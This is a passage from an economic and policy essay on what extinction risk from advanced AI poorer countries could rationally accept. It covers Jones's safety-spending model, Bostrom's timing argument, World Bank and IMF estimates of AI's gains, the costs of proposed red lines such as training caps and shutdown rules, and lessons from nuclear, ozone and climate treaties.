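In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much it is worth paying to make it less dangerous. He begins with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, more than the GDP per person of about $85,000.

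The right amount to spend is lower than that, because spending may not work. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, at most half of which spending could eliminate. Spending a whole year's GDP on safety would eliminate half of that half. He finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best figure falls to 8.3% if either the starting risk is 0.5% or a life is valued at $5 million instead of $10 million.

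The average across ten million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them, however, the best amount is nothing, usually because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate test. Spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the baseline this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

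To apply the test to the poorer country, suppose that all countries pay the same share of GDP into a common safety fund, and that the money works as well as in the American baseline. W depends on the value of a life-year, so it changes with the utility curve. On the logarithmic curve, W is about 0.46 in the poorer country and the test gives about 2.3, so the country should vote for a substantial contribution. On the bounded curve, W is about 0.075 and the test gives about 0.4, so it should vote for none. If the country had to act alone, free riding would return, and with a hundredth of America's GDP it would fail the test on either curve.

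No government spends close to 8% of GDP on AI safety, and a poor country could not do so without closing schools and hospitals. Cutting those services would lead to deaths, which Jones does not count because he assumes that safety spending comes out of ordinary consumption. A finance minister in Malawi would have to compare the lives that AI safety might save with the lives that vaccines would certainly save.

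### Longer lives as part of the prize

AI might also help people live longer. With bounded utility, this changes Jones's results more than any rise in consumption. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year as well as raising growth to 10%, the acceptable one-off risk with γ at 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. This is because extra years of life are in the same units as the years lost to extinction, and they don't have diminishing returns as extra consumption does.

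Such a gain could matter more in poor countries, where more people die early. Suppose AI lengthened people's remaining lives from 40 to 50 years in a poorer country and from 40 to 44 in a rich one, without changing consumption. The acceptable risk would be 20% in the poorer country and 9% in the rich one, whatever the curvature of utility over consumption. But many early deaths in poor countries come from malaria, unsafe births and dirty water, and bed nets, midwives and clean piped water can already prevent such deaths. If a country could get most of the extra years that way, it would have little reason to risk extinction for them.

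The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an extreme version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die anyway. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 years on average. If p is the risk of extinction, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

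The 97% figure describes average life expectancy under those assumptions, and Bostrom does not present it as an acceptable risk. Much of the paper is about how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The best delay is typically a few years, and is much longer only when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. He favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before deployment, when researchers can test the real system.

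Bostrom argues that poorer people should want superintelligence sooner because they have less to lose, more to gain and fewer years left to live. If policy gives extra weight to the worst-off, as some ethical theories recommend, the best date is even earlier. He admits that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but his paper leaves out that question, which is the main one for a country without frontier labs. If cures stayed expensive for decades, a Malian patient would bear the risk of superintelligence without being cured.

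In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI development and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote in an online discussion of the paper that he would not, all things considered, endorse its narrow focus on people alive today, though he thinks that focus might form part of a more plausible view.

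Both economic and philosophical models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. For any one person, the risk of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and taking that view would lower every acceptable risk given here. It might lower them especially for a small nation with its own language and customs, since Estonia would survive a disaster that killed a tenth of its people but not extinction.

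### Age, discounting and future generations

Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years to lose on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. He accepts that the gap in remaining years is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth.

In many pairs of countries, people in the poorer one may have more years of life to lose than people in the richer one. Bostrom estimates remaining life for the world as a whole at 40 years by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth. On recent UN figures, the same method gives about 43 years for India (72 minus 29) and about 36 for Japan (85 minus 49). It also understates remaining life where many children die, because people who survive childhood live longer than life expectancy at birth suggests.

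Having more years left to live does not change the figures in the table, because the gamble and the payments both last for life. It matters when people pay now for safety later. Suppose that limits on AI cost money for only ten years, after which the danger comes and the limits have cut the risk from 2% to 1%. Ignoring discounting, Americans with 30 years left after that decade should give up 16.5% of their consumption during it, on the logarithmic curve. People in the poorer country should give up 12.9% if they also have 30 years left, but 16.9% if they have 40, so ten extra years are enough to cancel the effect of poverty. On the bounded curve, ten extra years are not enough, because people in the poorer country should give up only 2.9% even with 40 years left, compared with 15.3% for Americans with 30.

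Discounting the future reduces the value of those later years and weakens the case for gambling on very long lives. With Bostrom's death rates and a discount rate of 3% a year, the limit of 97% in his simple comparison falls to about 44%. Discounting could have a larger effect on a poor country's willingness to pay for safety, because its government often has to borrow at high interest rates. A benefit that arrives in 30 years counts for 41% of its full value at 3%, but for less than 8% at 9%. High borrowing costs are a good reason for a government to ask for help with paying now, but they don't justify concluding that its citizens' lives in 2056 matter less.

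Counting people not yet born usually makes a country more cautious. When Jones lowers the discount rate to give future people more weight, the acceptable risk for an immediate jump to infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, with γ at 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because those future people would live longer too. When Jones adds to his spending model one future generation the size of today's population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, optimal US spending on safety rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

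Future generations could matter even more in a poorer country, because they may be much richer than their grandparents. The earlier example assumed ten years of payments, bounded utility and people with 40 years left to live. Adding one generation of the same size, whose members each live 80 years at American levels of consumption, raises the share worth giving up from 2.9% to 13%. But people living on $10,000 a year would then be making sacrifices for descendants four times as rich, and many voters would think that unfair.

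Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* gives a more general reason for caution about this argument. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Taken on its own, the longtermist argument implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. On the logarithmic curve, this is also true for the poorer country, without any appeal to future generations.

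### Who takes the gamble

A country's average consumption hides large differences between its citizens. Ministers and business owners in a poor country may live as well as comfortable Americans, and on either curve they should personally accept about as little risk as Americans do. But leaders have other reasons to accept more risk. Voters in an election two years away can reward growth before then but can't punish a catastrophe in 2045. Leaders are also usually older than the people they govern, and by Bostrom's reasoning old people should want the gamble sooner. Paul Biya was 92 when official results gave him another term as Cameroon's president in 2025, and the country's median age was about 19.

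Governments in rich countries also care mostly about their own people. A reply in the discussion of Bostrom's paper points out that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries, let alone people who may live in future millennia. Jones's planner, by contrast, chooses for everyone and counts each person equally. American and Chinese companies and their governments choose how fast to develop frontier AI, and they have not asked Zambians what risk they would accept.

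The risk a poorer country can rationally accept also depends on how likely it is to receive the reward. If it has only a 50% chance of getting the doubling of consumption, the highest acceptable risk on the logarithmic curve falls from 13.1% to 7%, below the American figure of 10.4%. If the doubling goes entirely to other countries, the acceptable risk is zero on both curves, however poor the country is.

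## What would such countries gain from AI, and would red lines take it away?

How much a poorer country should give up for safety depends on what it would gain from AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, makes the boldest official claim, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

The Bank's claim is about expertise. Training enough doctors, agronomists and tax officials takes generations, and AI could make part of their knowledge available to people who now do without it. The claim is not a forecast of economic growth. A century of growth at 2% a year would make people about seven times richer, and doing that in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year.

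Some projects have had strong results. In Ghana, a program called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, some farmers who received AI weather forecasts spent up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560. But the Bank concedes that there is little firm evidence that AI raises growth or improves services at scale. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care.

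The gains also depend on governments acting swiftly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions, according to the World Bank's press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). These gaps are wide. About a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity, and 89% of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income ones.

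### What the IMF's 4% depends on

In July the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated what these gaps cost Sub-Saharan Africa. Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, calculate the gain in productivity over ten years by adding up, across all sectors of the economy,

weight × exposure × adoption × saving

Exposure is the share of a sector's tasks that AI can affect, adoption is the share of workers or firms that use AI, and saving is how much AI cuts the cost of those tasks. The weight is the sector's output divided by GDP. Higher productivity also attracts investment, which roughly doubles the effect on GDP in the model.

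Under current conditions, AI would raise Sub-Saharan Africa's productivity by only 0.2% and its GDP by 0.4% over the decade. About four fifths of the region's jobs, many of them in farming, have little exposure to today's AI, and fewer than one worker in ten uses it. If AI spreads faster and reaches more sectors, and if power, internet access and skills improve, productivity would rise by 2.1% and GDP by about 4%. CNA's *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* quotes Schindler calling the low figure "a rounding error".

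Even the high figure is roughly one extra year of growth at the region's recent pace. For the poorer country in the earlier example, a permanent gain of that size would justify a one-off extinction risk of about 0.8% on the logarithmic curve. The method leaves out inventions AI might make possible, so the true gain could be much larger. Schindler and colleagues describe the low case as a picture of present conditions, not a prediction.

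Because the formula multiplies its terms, it helps show how much a limit on frontier AI would reduce the gains from AI. Such a limit holds down exposure and savings, which depend on what AI can do, but adoption depends mostly on electricity, internet access and skills. As an example with invented figures, suppose an economy has one sector with a weight of 1. If AI affects 20% of tasks, 8% of firms use it and it saves 15% on each affected task, productivity rises by 0.24%. Better AI that affected 40% of tasks would raise productivity by 0.48%. Today's AI with 50% adoption would raise it by 1.5%, and both changes together would raise it by 3%.

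A country with unreliable power loses little if AI stops improving, and would gain far more from a better grid than from better AI. It would lose more from such a halt as it became ready to use AI. Niger would lose almost nothing from limits on AI today but might lose more in 2045, and Vietnam might already lose a good deal.

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, value the working time that AI now saves at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. They find that AI is still little used in developing economies outside a small group of professionals, and they identify not having English as an official language as one obstacle.

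### Gains that go to someone else

A country can adopt AI widely and still end up worse off if AI lowers the price of its exports. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work Abungu and colleagues draw on in their warning about cheap labour, argue that AI is likely to worsen poorer countries' terms of trade, meaning that their exports would buy fewer imports. Suppose a country earns $1 billion a year from back-office work for foreign companies and spends the money on imported medicine and machinery. If AI lets customers do the same work for 40% less, the country may have to cut its prices by as much to keep them. Even if nobody lost a job, the same work would then pay for only $600 million of imports.

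Abungu and colleagues expect most of the productivity gains to go to the countries that develop advanced AI and have the infrastructure and skilled workers to use it. Poorer countries would also lose the export-led manufacturing that many have relied on to develop, and their weaker economies would leave them with even less bargaining power.

The World Bank is more hopeful about jobs. It estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, puts 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation and could make people noticeably more productive in 16.2%. In high-income countries, the figures are 14.2% and 18.7%. Schindler and colleagues are less hopeful about Sub-Saharan Africa, where they estimate that about 13% of jobs are at significant risk of replacement and almost 10% stand to benefit. Much of the difference must come from method, since one would expect the poorest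 region to have fewer exposed office jobs than the average developing country. Schindler and colleagues sort whole occupations into categories and assume that a job involves similar tasks everywhere, which they acknowledge may be wrong.

The optimists and pessimists are partly describing different technologies. The World Bank's job figures cover today's AI, while Abungu and colleagues write about far more capable systems. The Bank also warns that AI could eventually remove many of the middle-class jobs through which people escape poverty, according to Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era*. In June, two months before it promised a century of progress in a decade, the World Bank (2026) called AI's effect on growth highly uncertain.

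If the pessimists are right, limits that slow frontier AI could help a latecomer even if there were no danger of losing control. The Philippines, for example, has a large call-centre industry and would gain time to move people into other work. Only a broad limit would give it that time, since an AI system can replace a call centre without copying itself or resisting shutdown.

### What a limit could take away

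A country might lose the use of existing AI, the better or cheaper AI it would otherwise get later, or the chance to build frontier models itself. The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing tools and adapt them to local needs before trying to build frontier models. Most of the gains it describes come from adopting and adapting. It considers building frontier models unrealistic for most countries in the near future, because the largest American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

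A ban on AI systems that replicate without human authorisation would affect almost none of these benefits. Neither teaching fractions with Rori nor forecasting the weather requires an AI system to copy itself onto other machines. Some future agents might be more useful if they could replicate freely, but the proposed line would still allow them to replicate with permission.

The effect of a rule that people must be able to shut a system down is harder to assess, because it depends on who must be able to do so. If the operator of each copy must be able to stop it, a ministry in Dakar that runs Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can comply because it can turn off its own server. If the developer must be able to stop every copy, no model with published weights could comply. Alibaba, for example, has no access to the ministry's server. Countries adapt AI largely by building on models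 with published weights. The World Bank's examples include Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia.

A serious argument for the strict version is that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Negotiators could limit the damage by applying the strict version only to models above some level of capability. Copies people had already downloaded would keep working either way.

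A requirement to prove safety before release would mainly affect later models. If developers could not meet the standard, poorer countries would keep today's AI but have to wait for anything better. The cost of proving safety would also burden small developers most. Testing that cost $20 million would add 2% to the cost of a model trained for $1 billion, but would double the cost of one trained for $20 million.

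Caps on training are the broadest of these limits, and their effect depends on where they are set. A cap at 10²⁶ operations, the level that marks a frontier developer, would by definition allow all the training that latecomers had done by July 2026. But it would stop some of the improvements that latecomers could later buy from others.

The MIRI draft treaty sets its ban a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴ operations. The largest 2023 version of Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, has 180 billion weights and was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would ban training that model again. It would affect adapting models much less. Training a 70-billion-weight model further on a billion tokens of Swahili would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, well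 below the 10²² at which the draft's monitoring begins. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, could do this in about a day.

| Limit | Use of existing AI | Better or cheaper AI later | Building frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unauthorised self-replication | No loss | Almost none | Almost none |
| Each operator must be able to shut its copy down | Almost none | Little | Little |
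| The developer must be able to shut every copy down | Little, as downloaded copies survive | No new open-weight models | Possible, but not with published weights |
| Proof of safety before release | None if existing models are exempt | Delay, perhaps a long one | Costlier, especially for newcomers |
| Training cap at 10²⁶ operations | No loss | Only gains that need larger runs | Option closed |
| Training cap at 10²⁴ operations | Little, but monitoring of larger clusters | Much slower progress | Option closed, along with mid-sized national models |

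Even under a cap, AI would keep getting cheaper if research on efficiency could continue. The cost of training a model to a given standard falls an estimated tenfold every two years, so a hospital in Lusaka could still expect to pay less each year for a model as good as today's best.

Falling costs also make the chance to build frontier models more valuable than it looks. CNA reports a deal in which the African company Cassava Technologies and Nvidia plan to install 12,000 AI chips in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. If these were H100s in one place, running at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three days and 10²⁶ in about eight months. In practice, the chips will be spread over five countries and used by customers, and the leading American models already use more than 10²⁶ operations. But an African consortium that could not match OpenAI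 today might have a reasonable chance of building a strong model in the 2030s. A permanent cap would remove that chance, while a cap that expired unless governments renewed it would only postpone it.

### Who does the checking

If every government had to certify the models its citizens use, Malawi would have to test systems that most advanced economies cannot assess, or go without them. Accepting American or Chinese certificates would be cheaper, but either government could then withhold approval during a trade dispute. An international body could test each model once for every country. It would need funding and access to models that developers guard closely, and poorer countries would want seats on its board in case incumbents used the tests to keep out competitors.

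Enforcing a cap on training requires inspectors to monitor chips, not test how models behave. A country that rents all its AI from abroad and has no large data centres would lose nothing from these inspections. In Kenya or South Africa, inspectors would monitor Cassava's machines, and under the MIRI draft they would answer to a council initially run by the United States and China. The machines could go on serving hospitals and banks, but the countries would lose some sovereignty, which may matter as much to a Kenyan minister as a few tenths of a percent of GDP.

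### Does safety help countries adopt AI?

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that poorer countries need AI safety to benefit from AI at all. They reason that countries with few resources suffer most when technology fails, that people adopt only technology they trust, and that investors prefer predictable rules.

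Their evidence is uneven. They report that the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica cost about 2.4% of its annual GDP, which is more than half of what the IMF thinks AI might add to Sub-Saharan Africa's GDP in ten years. They also write that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. Those two figures can't both be right, because African output that year was well over $2 trillion, and $4.12 billion is less than 0.2% of that.

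Kenya's mobile-money service M-PESA is their example of trust. People adopted it partly because of its strong institutional backing and good security. But it started in 2007, before Kenya had a law on electronic money, and the central bank supervised it while the rules were developed. The case supports secure design and attentive officials more than it supports strict rules in advance.

They also cite the Bataan nuclear power plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced electricity, as a failure to consider local risks. A new government shelved it in 1986, shortly after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union. Wiaterek and colleagues do not mention it, but Bataan also suggests that an accident in one country can lead to another country losing the technology. If a frontier company lost control of an AI system and the public turned against AI everywhere, Ghana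 might lose Rori. A red line that prevented the accident would have protected Ghana's access.

This is a better argument for red lines than the general one about trust. Most of the spending that Wiaterek and colleagues recommend would secure systems inside the adopting country, which its government can do without a treaty. It also isn't clear that a lack of trust holds adoption back, since they say themselves that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. The World Bank finds that firms mainly lack information and finance, and that governments in developing countries mainly cite a lack of skills, connectivity and data. Perlo worked at CeSIA, which helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines on the day the commentary appeared.

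### Flexibility and a share of the benefits

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva, has published a case for flexible rules by its programme officer Danish (2026). *AI and the Global South* argues that a government that moves too fast on AI exposes its people to harms nobody yet understands, while one that moves too slowly falls behind. It proposes a "smart mix" of broad rules for common risks, stricter rules for particular industries, and ways to revise both as evidence comes in.

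Countries can keep their AI policies flexible while agreeing to a few fixed international prohibitions. Nigeria and Bolivia may need different rules for AI in banking or farming, but neither has a local reason to want systems that nobody can switch off. A treaty would conflict with that flexibility if it also prescribed how every country should license or test AI.

*Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) focuses on who benefits from AI. Danish asks the Panel to assess how access to frontier models is changing, who captures the value AI creates, and whether existing ways of sharing benefits work or new ones are needed. Poorer countries supply data, users and labour, and Danish argues that they get little in return. Danish also asks the Panel to respect developing countries' own policy choices and to encourage technology transfer.

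Letting another country use an existing model costs a developer little beyond the computing power, but much of that use would do no good without electricity and trained staff. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that closing the gap in internet access by 2030 would take $2.6 to $2.8 trillion, as Danish notes in the February paper. Frontier countries will not pay that much for signatures on a red lines agreement. Offering free access to models would be much cheaper, but it would also be much less useful to a country like Niger.

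### Dependence, and what Washington and Beijing offer

Danish also warns that poorer countries could get stuck as suppliers of data and cheap labour while the profits from AI go elsewhere. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, made a similar complaint at the UN in September about relying on technologies and rules from abroad, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

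Much of this dependence exists, and could deepen, without any red lines. The World Bank notes that the share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020. Latecomers could therefore lose access to good open models because developers stop publishing them. The World Bank advises countries to ensure that their national systems can work with several providers.

The United States offers access mainly through its companies. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a programme to export complete American packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with help from federal lenders. The World Bank finds that the signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, have strong defence and trade ties with Washington, which suggests that the closest partners will not be the poorest countries. Private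 deals reach beyond these partners. Besides Nvidia's agreement with Cassava, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. Trump told the UN in September that warnings about AI were vastly overblown, so the United States is in effect offering countries access to AI instead of limits on it.

China mainly offers these countries free models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. It also sponsored the 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China presents this help alongside proposals for international rules, which appeals to governments that want a say in those rules. However, a body hosted in China would give China considerable influence over the rules.

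The American and Chinese offers create different kinds of dependence. A hospital that uses an American model over the internet gets a stronger system, but the company can cut it off at any time. A hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own server can keep it indefinitely, but it still needs chips, which are usually American designs, and has no right to the next version. Many countries will reasonably use both.

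A shutdown rule could push this choice toward closed models. Only companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply with the strict version. American companies sell most of the leading closed models, while Chinese companies now publish many of the best open ones. The entrenchment objection is well founded here, because the strict rule would move latecomers from models they can keep to models that a foreign company can switch off. A version that gives each operator the switch would avoid this, but would do less to contain a dangerous model whose weights are already public.

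## How did countries act when they shared a danger but not the technology?

Before AI, countries had already faced dangers that other countries controlled. Nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and fossil fuels have all threatened people who had little part in making or using them. The shared danger did not always produce a shared policy. Most of the threatened countries pressed for strict limits on nuclear weapons, but India and China refused to limit ozone-destroying chemicals until richer countries agreed to pay, and developing countries are still divided over climate change.

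### Nuclear weapons

A large nuclear war could kill more people in countries that took no part in it than in those that did. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the climate for about a decade. *Extinction of the human species* reports a 2022 estimate by Xia and colleagues that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

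Most of these people would starve. Xia and colleagues modelled how the soot would affect crops and fish, then estimated how many people each country could feed in the second year, once stored food had run out. In their largest India–Pakistan scenario, 500 warheads kill 164 million people directly and leave about 2.5 billion without food. China, which is not at war, loses 84% of its food calories if farmers keep feeding livestock as usual. India loses only 22%, not counting damage from the fighting, because the cooling harms farming most at higher latitudes.

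These figures depend on severe assumptions. India and Pakistan together have only about 350 warheads, and Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects. Xia and colleagues also assume that countries stop exporting food. If the world shared its food evenly, ate the crops it now feeds to animals and wasted no food at home, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest India–Pakistan war modelled. The danger to countries in Africa and the Middle East that import much of their food therefore depends partly on how exporters would behave.

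The main treaty on nuclear weapons favours the countries that already had them, and critics fear red lines would do the same for AI. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any. In return, Article IV affirms their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members that can help them develop it to do so. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

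Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Few of them could have built a bomb soon, and many worried more about a neighbour getting the bomb than about not having one themselves. India objected that the treaty was discriminatory, never joined, and built its own weapons.

Members have received some of the civilian help they were promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and supports peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) count such benefit-sharing among the ways security agreements attract members. They also note that the IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology.

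Progress on disarmament has disappointed many of the countries that gave up the bomb. The world's arsenals have shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, but the American–Russian war that Xia and colleagues modelled used only 4,400. Russia stopped allowing American inspections in 2022. At the UN in 2017, Iran's delegate complained that nuclear-armed states were still upgrading their arsenals, and Liechtenstein's delegate objected that they were still spending tremendous resources on them.

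Iran's case shows how trust can fail on both sides. It ran a secret nuclear programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. In 2015 it accepted strict limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance when the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran then began to abandon the limits. A government considering limits on AI in return for access to American models could reasonably ask whether the agreement would last beyond the next American election.

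Frustration over disarmament led to a second treaty, a complete ban on nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted for on 7 July 2017. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. Members may not make, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. According to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*, Cuba's delegate said that no country was safe from the madness of a nuclear attack. South Africa's delegate said that her government, which had given up its own nuclear programme, had come under "incredible" pressure not to take part.

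The nuclear-armed states and many of their allies stayed away from the UN talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to UN News Centre's *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2017). Britain, France and the United States said the treaty ignored threats such as North Korea, according to The National's *UN adopts treaty on nuclear weapons* (2017).

The vote is a clear case of countries without a technology wanting stricter limits than the countries that have it. But most of the 122 gave up almost nothing, because they had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Countries with something to lose were more cautious. The Dutch delegate said the ban was incompatible with her country's NATO commitments and impossible to verify. Japan, the only country attacked with nuclear weapons, relies on American ones for protection and did not join the negotiations. Sweden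 voted for the treaty but never signed it. The ban took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it has not eliminated any warheads.

### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy this ozone. Two chemists proposed this in 1974, but years of further research were inconclusive. Governments did not agree to cut CFCs until the 1987 Montreal Protocol, after British scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

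At the time, developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs (Pfluger, 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). India and China used very little, but their demand was growing fast and both had invested in CFC factories. Pfluger reports a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double world CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four followed the protocol's rules.

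India and China refused to join. A Chinese official said that China would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, because it had a fifth of the world's people. But he added that the call for modernisation was "so irresistible" that China would go on making ozone-damaging chemicals.

India objected that rich countries had caused the damage and should repair it. Its officials feared that Indian firms would come to depend on foreign companies for substitute chemicals, and critics spoke of "green imperialism". Enforcement would also have been difficult. Two thirds of the Indian businesses using CFCs were small or informal, many barely made a profit, and the government did not know how to find them all.

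India was probably also in less danger than Europe. The head of the World Meteorological Organization told governments in 1990 that ozone over central Europe and Canada was falling by nearly 0.5% a year. Near the equator, it had fallen by only 2–3% in 11 years.

The 1987 protocol let countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay their cuts by ten years. India and China also wanted rich countries to pay for the change. In London in June 1990, rich countries agreed to do so through a new Multilateral Fund. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the fund would have up to $240 million for its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States. Rich countries also agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and developing countries were to follow ten years later.

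The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) shows how UNEP and the governments tried to make the offer credible. Article 10 provided money, on top of existing aid, for "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. Developing and developed countries each had seven seats on the fund's executive committee, and decisions made without consensus needed a majority within each group. Britain promised at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, so India and China could see that their joining would increase the funding.

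The agreement also protected developing countries if the money did not come. A country that could not meet its obligations because it received too little funding or technology could notify the other members. They then had to consider the case at their next meeting and could not start proceedings against the country in the meantime. Its duties therefore depended on rich countries keeping their promises, whereas the NPT's ban on acquiring weapons does not depend on disarmament.

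Countries outside the protocol also came under trade pressure. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them from January 1993, and bans on products containing CFCs were to follow. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010) shows that China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. About 20 other countries joined in 1992, the last year before the ban on sales. The funding and the trade pressure came so close together that their effects cannot be separated by date, and Pfluger thinks that India responded to both. Neither was necessary for every country. Mexico was the first to ratify the protocol, in March 1988, before the fund existed.

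World consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals, weighted by the damage they do, fell by about 75% between 1986 and 1995, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica about 25 years later. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol.

Sharma (1995) wrote in *The phase continues* that India had expected $2 billion in payments and received just over $10 million. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* put the cost to India at about $1.6 billion, while the fund had approved some $24 million. India still phased out nearly all its CFCs by the 2010 deadline. Either the early estimates were much too high, or Indian businesses and consumers paid much of the cost themselves.

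### Climate change

Dialogue Earth notes that the 1990 ozone deal reflects the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, every country has a duty to act, but countries that did more of the damage and can afford more should do more and move first. Governments wrote the principle into the UN climate convention of 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied it by setting binding targets for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, partly because it set no limits for China and India.

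Rising seas could make parts of the Maldives and the Marshall Islands uninhabitable, but small island states together produce less than 1% of the world's emissions. In 1994 their alliance proposed that industrialised countries cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005, a far deeper cut than the Kyoto Protocol later required. They then campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 included that limit as a goal to pursue.

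India also stands to lose a great deal from climate change, through heatwaves, floods and failed harvests. But hundreds of millions of Indians still use little energy, and the country emits about two tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year, compared with about 14 in the United States. At the Glasgow climate talks in 2021, India, with China's support, got the wording on coal power in the final text changed from "phase out" to "phase down." The Marshall Islands and Fiji were among the countries that objected.

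A strict global climate target would have required little from the islands and might have saved their territory, but India would have had to change how it powered its factories and homes. The islands were no more generous than India, since other countries would have had to make most of the cuts they asked for. Saudi Arabia has also resisted strict targets, even though its summers are already extremely hot, because its economy depends largely on selling oil.

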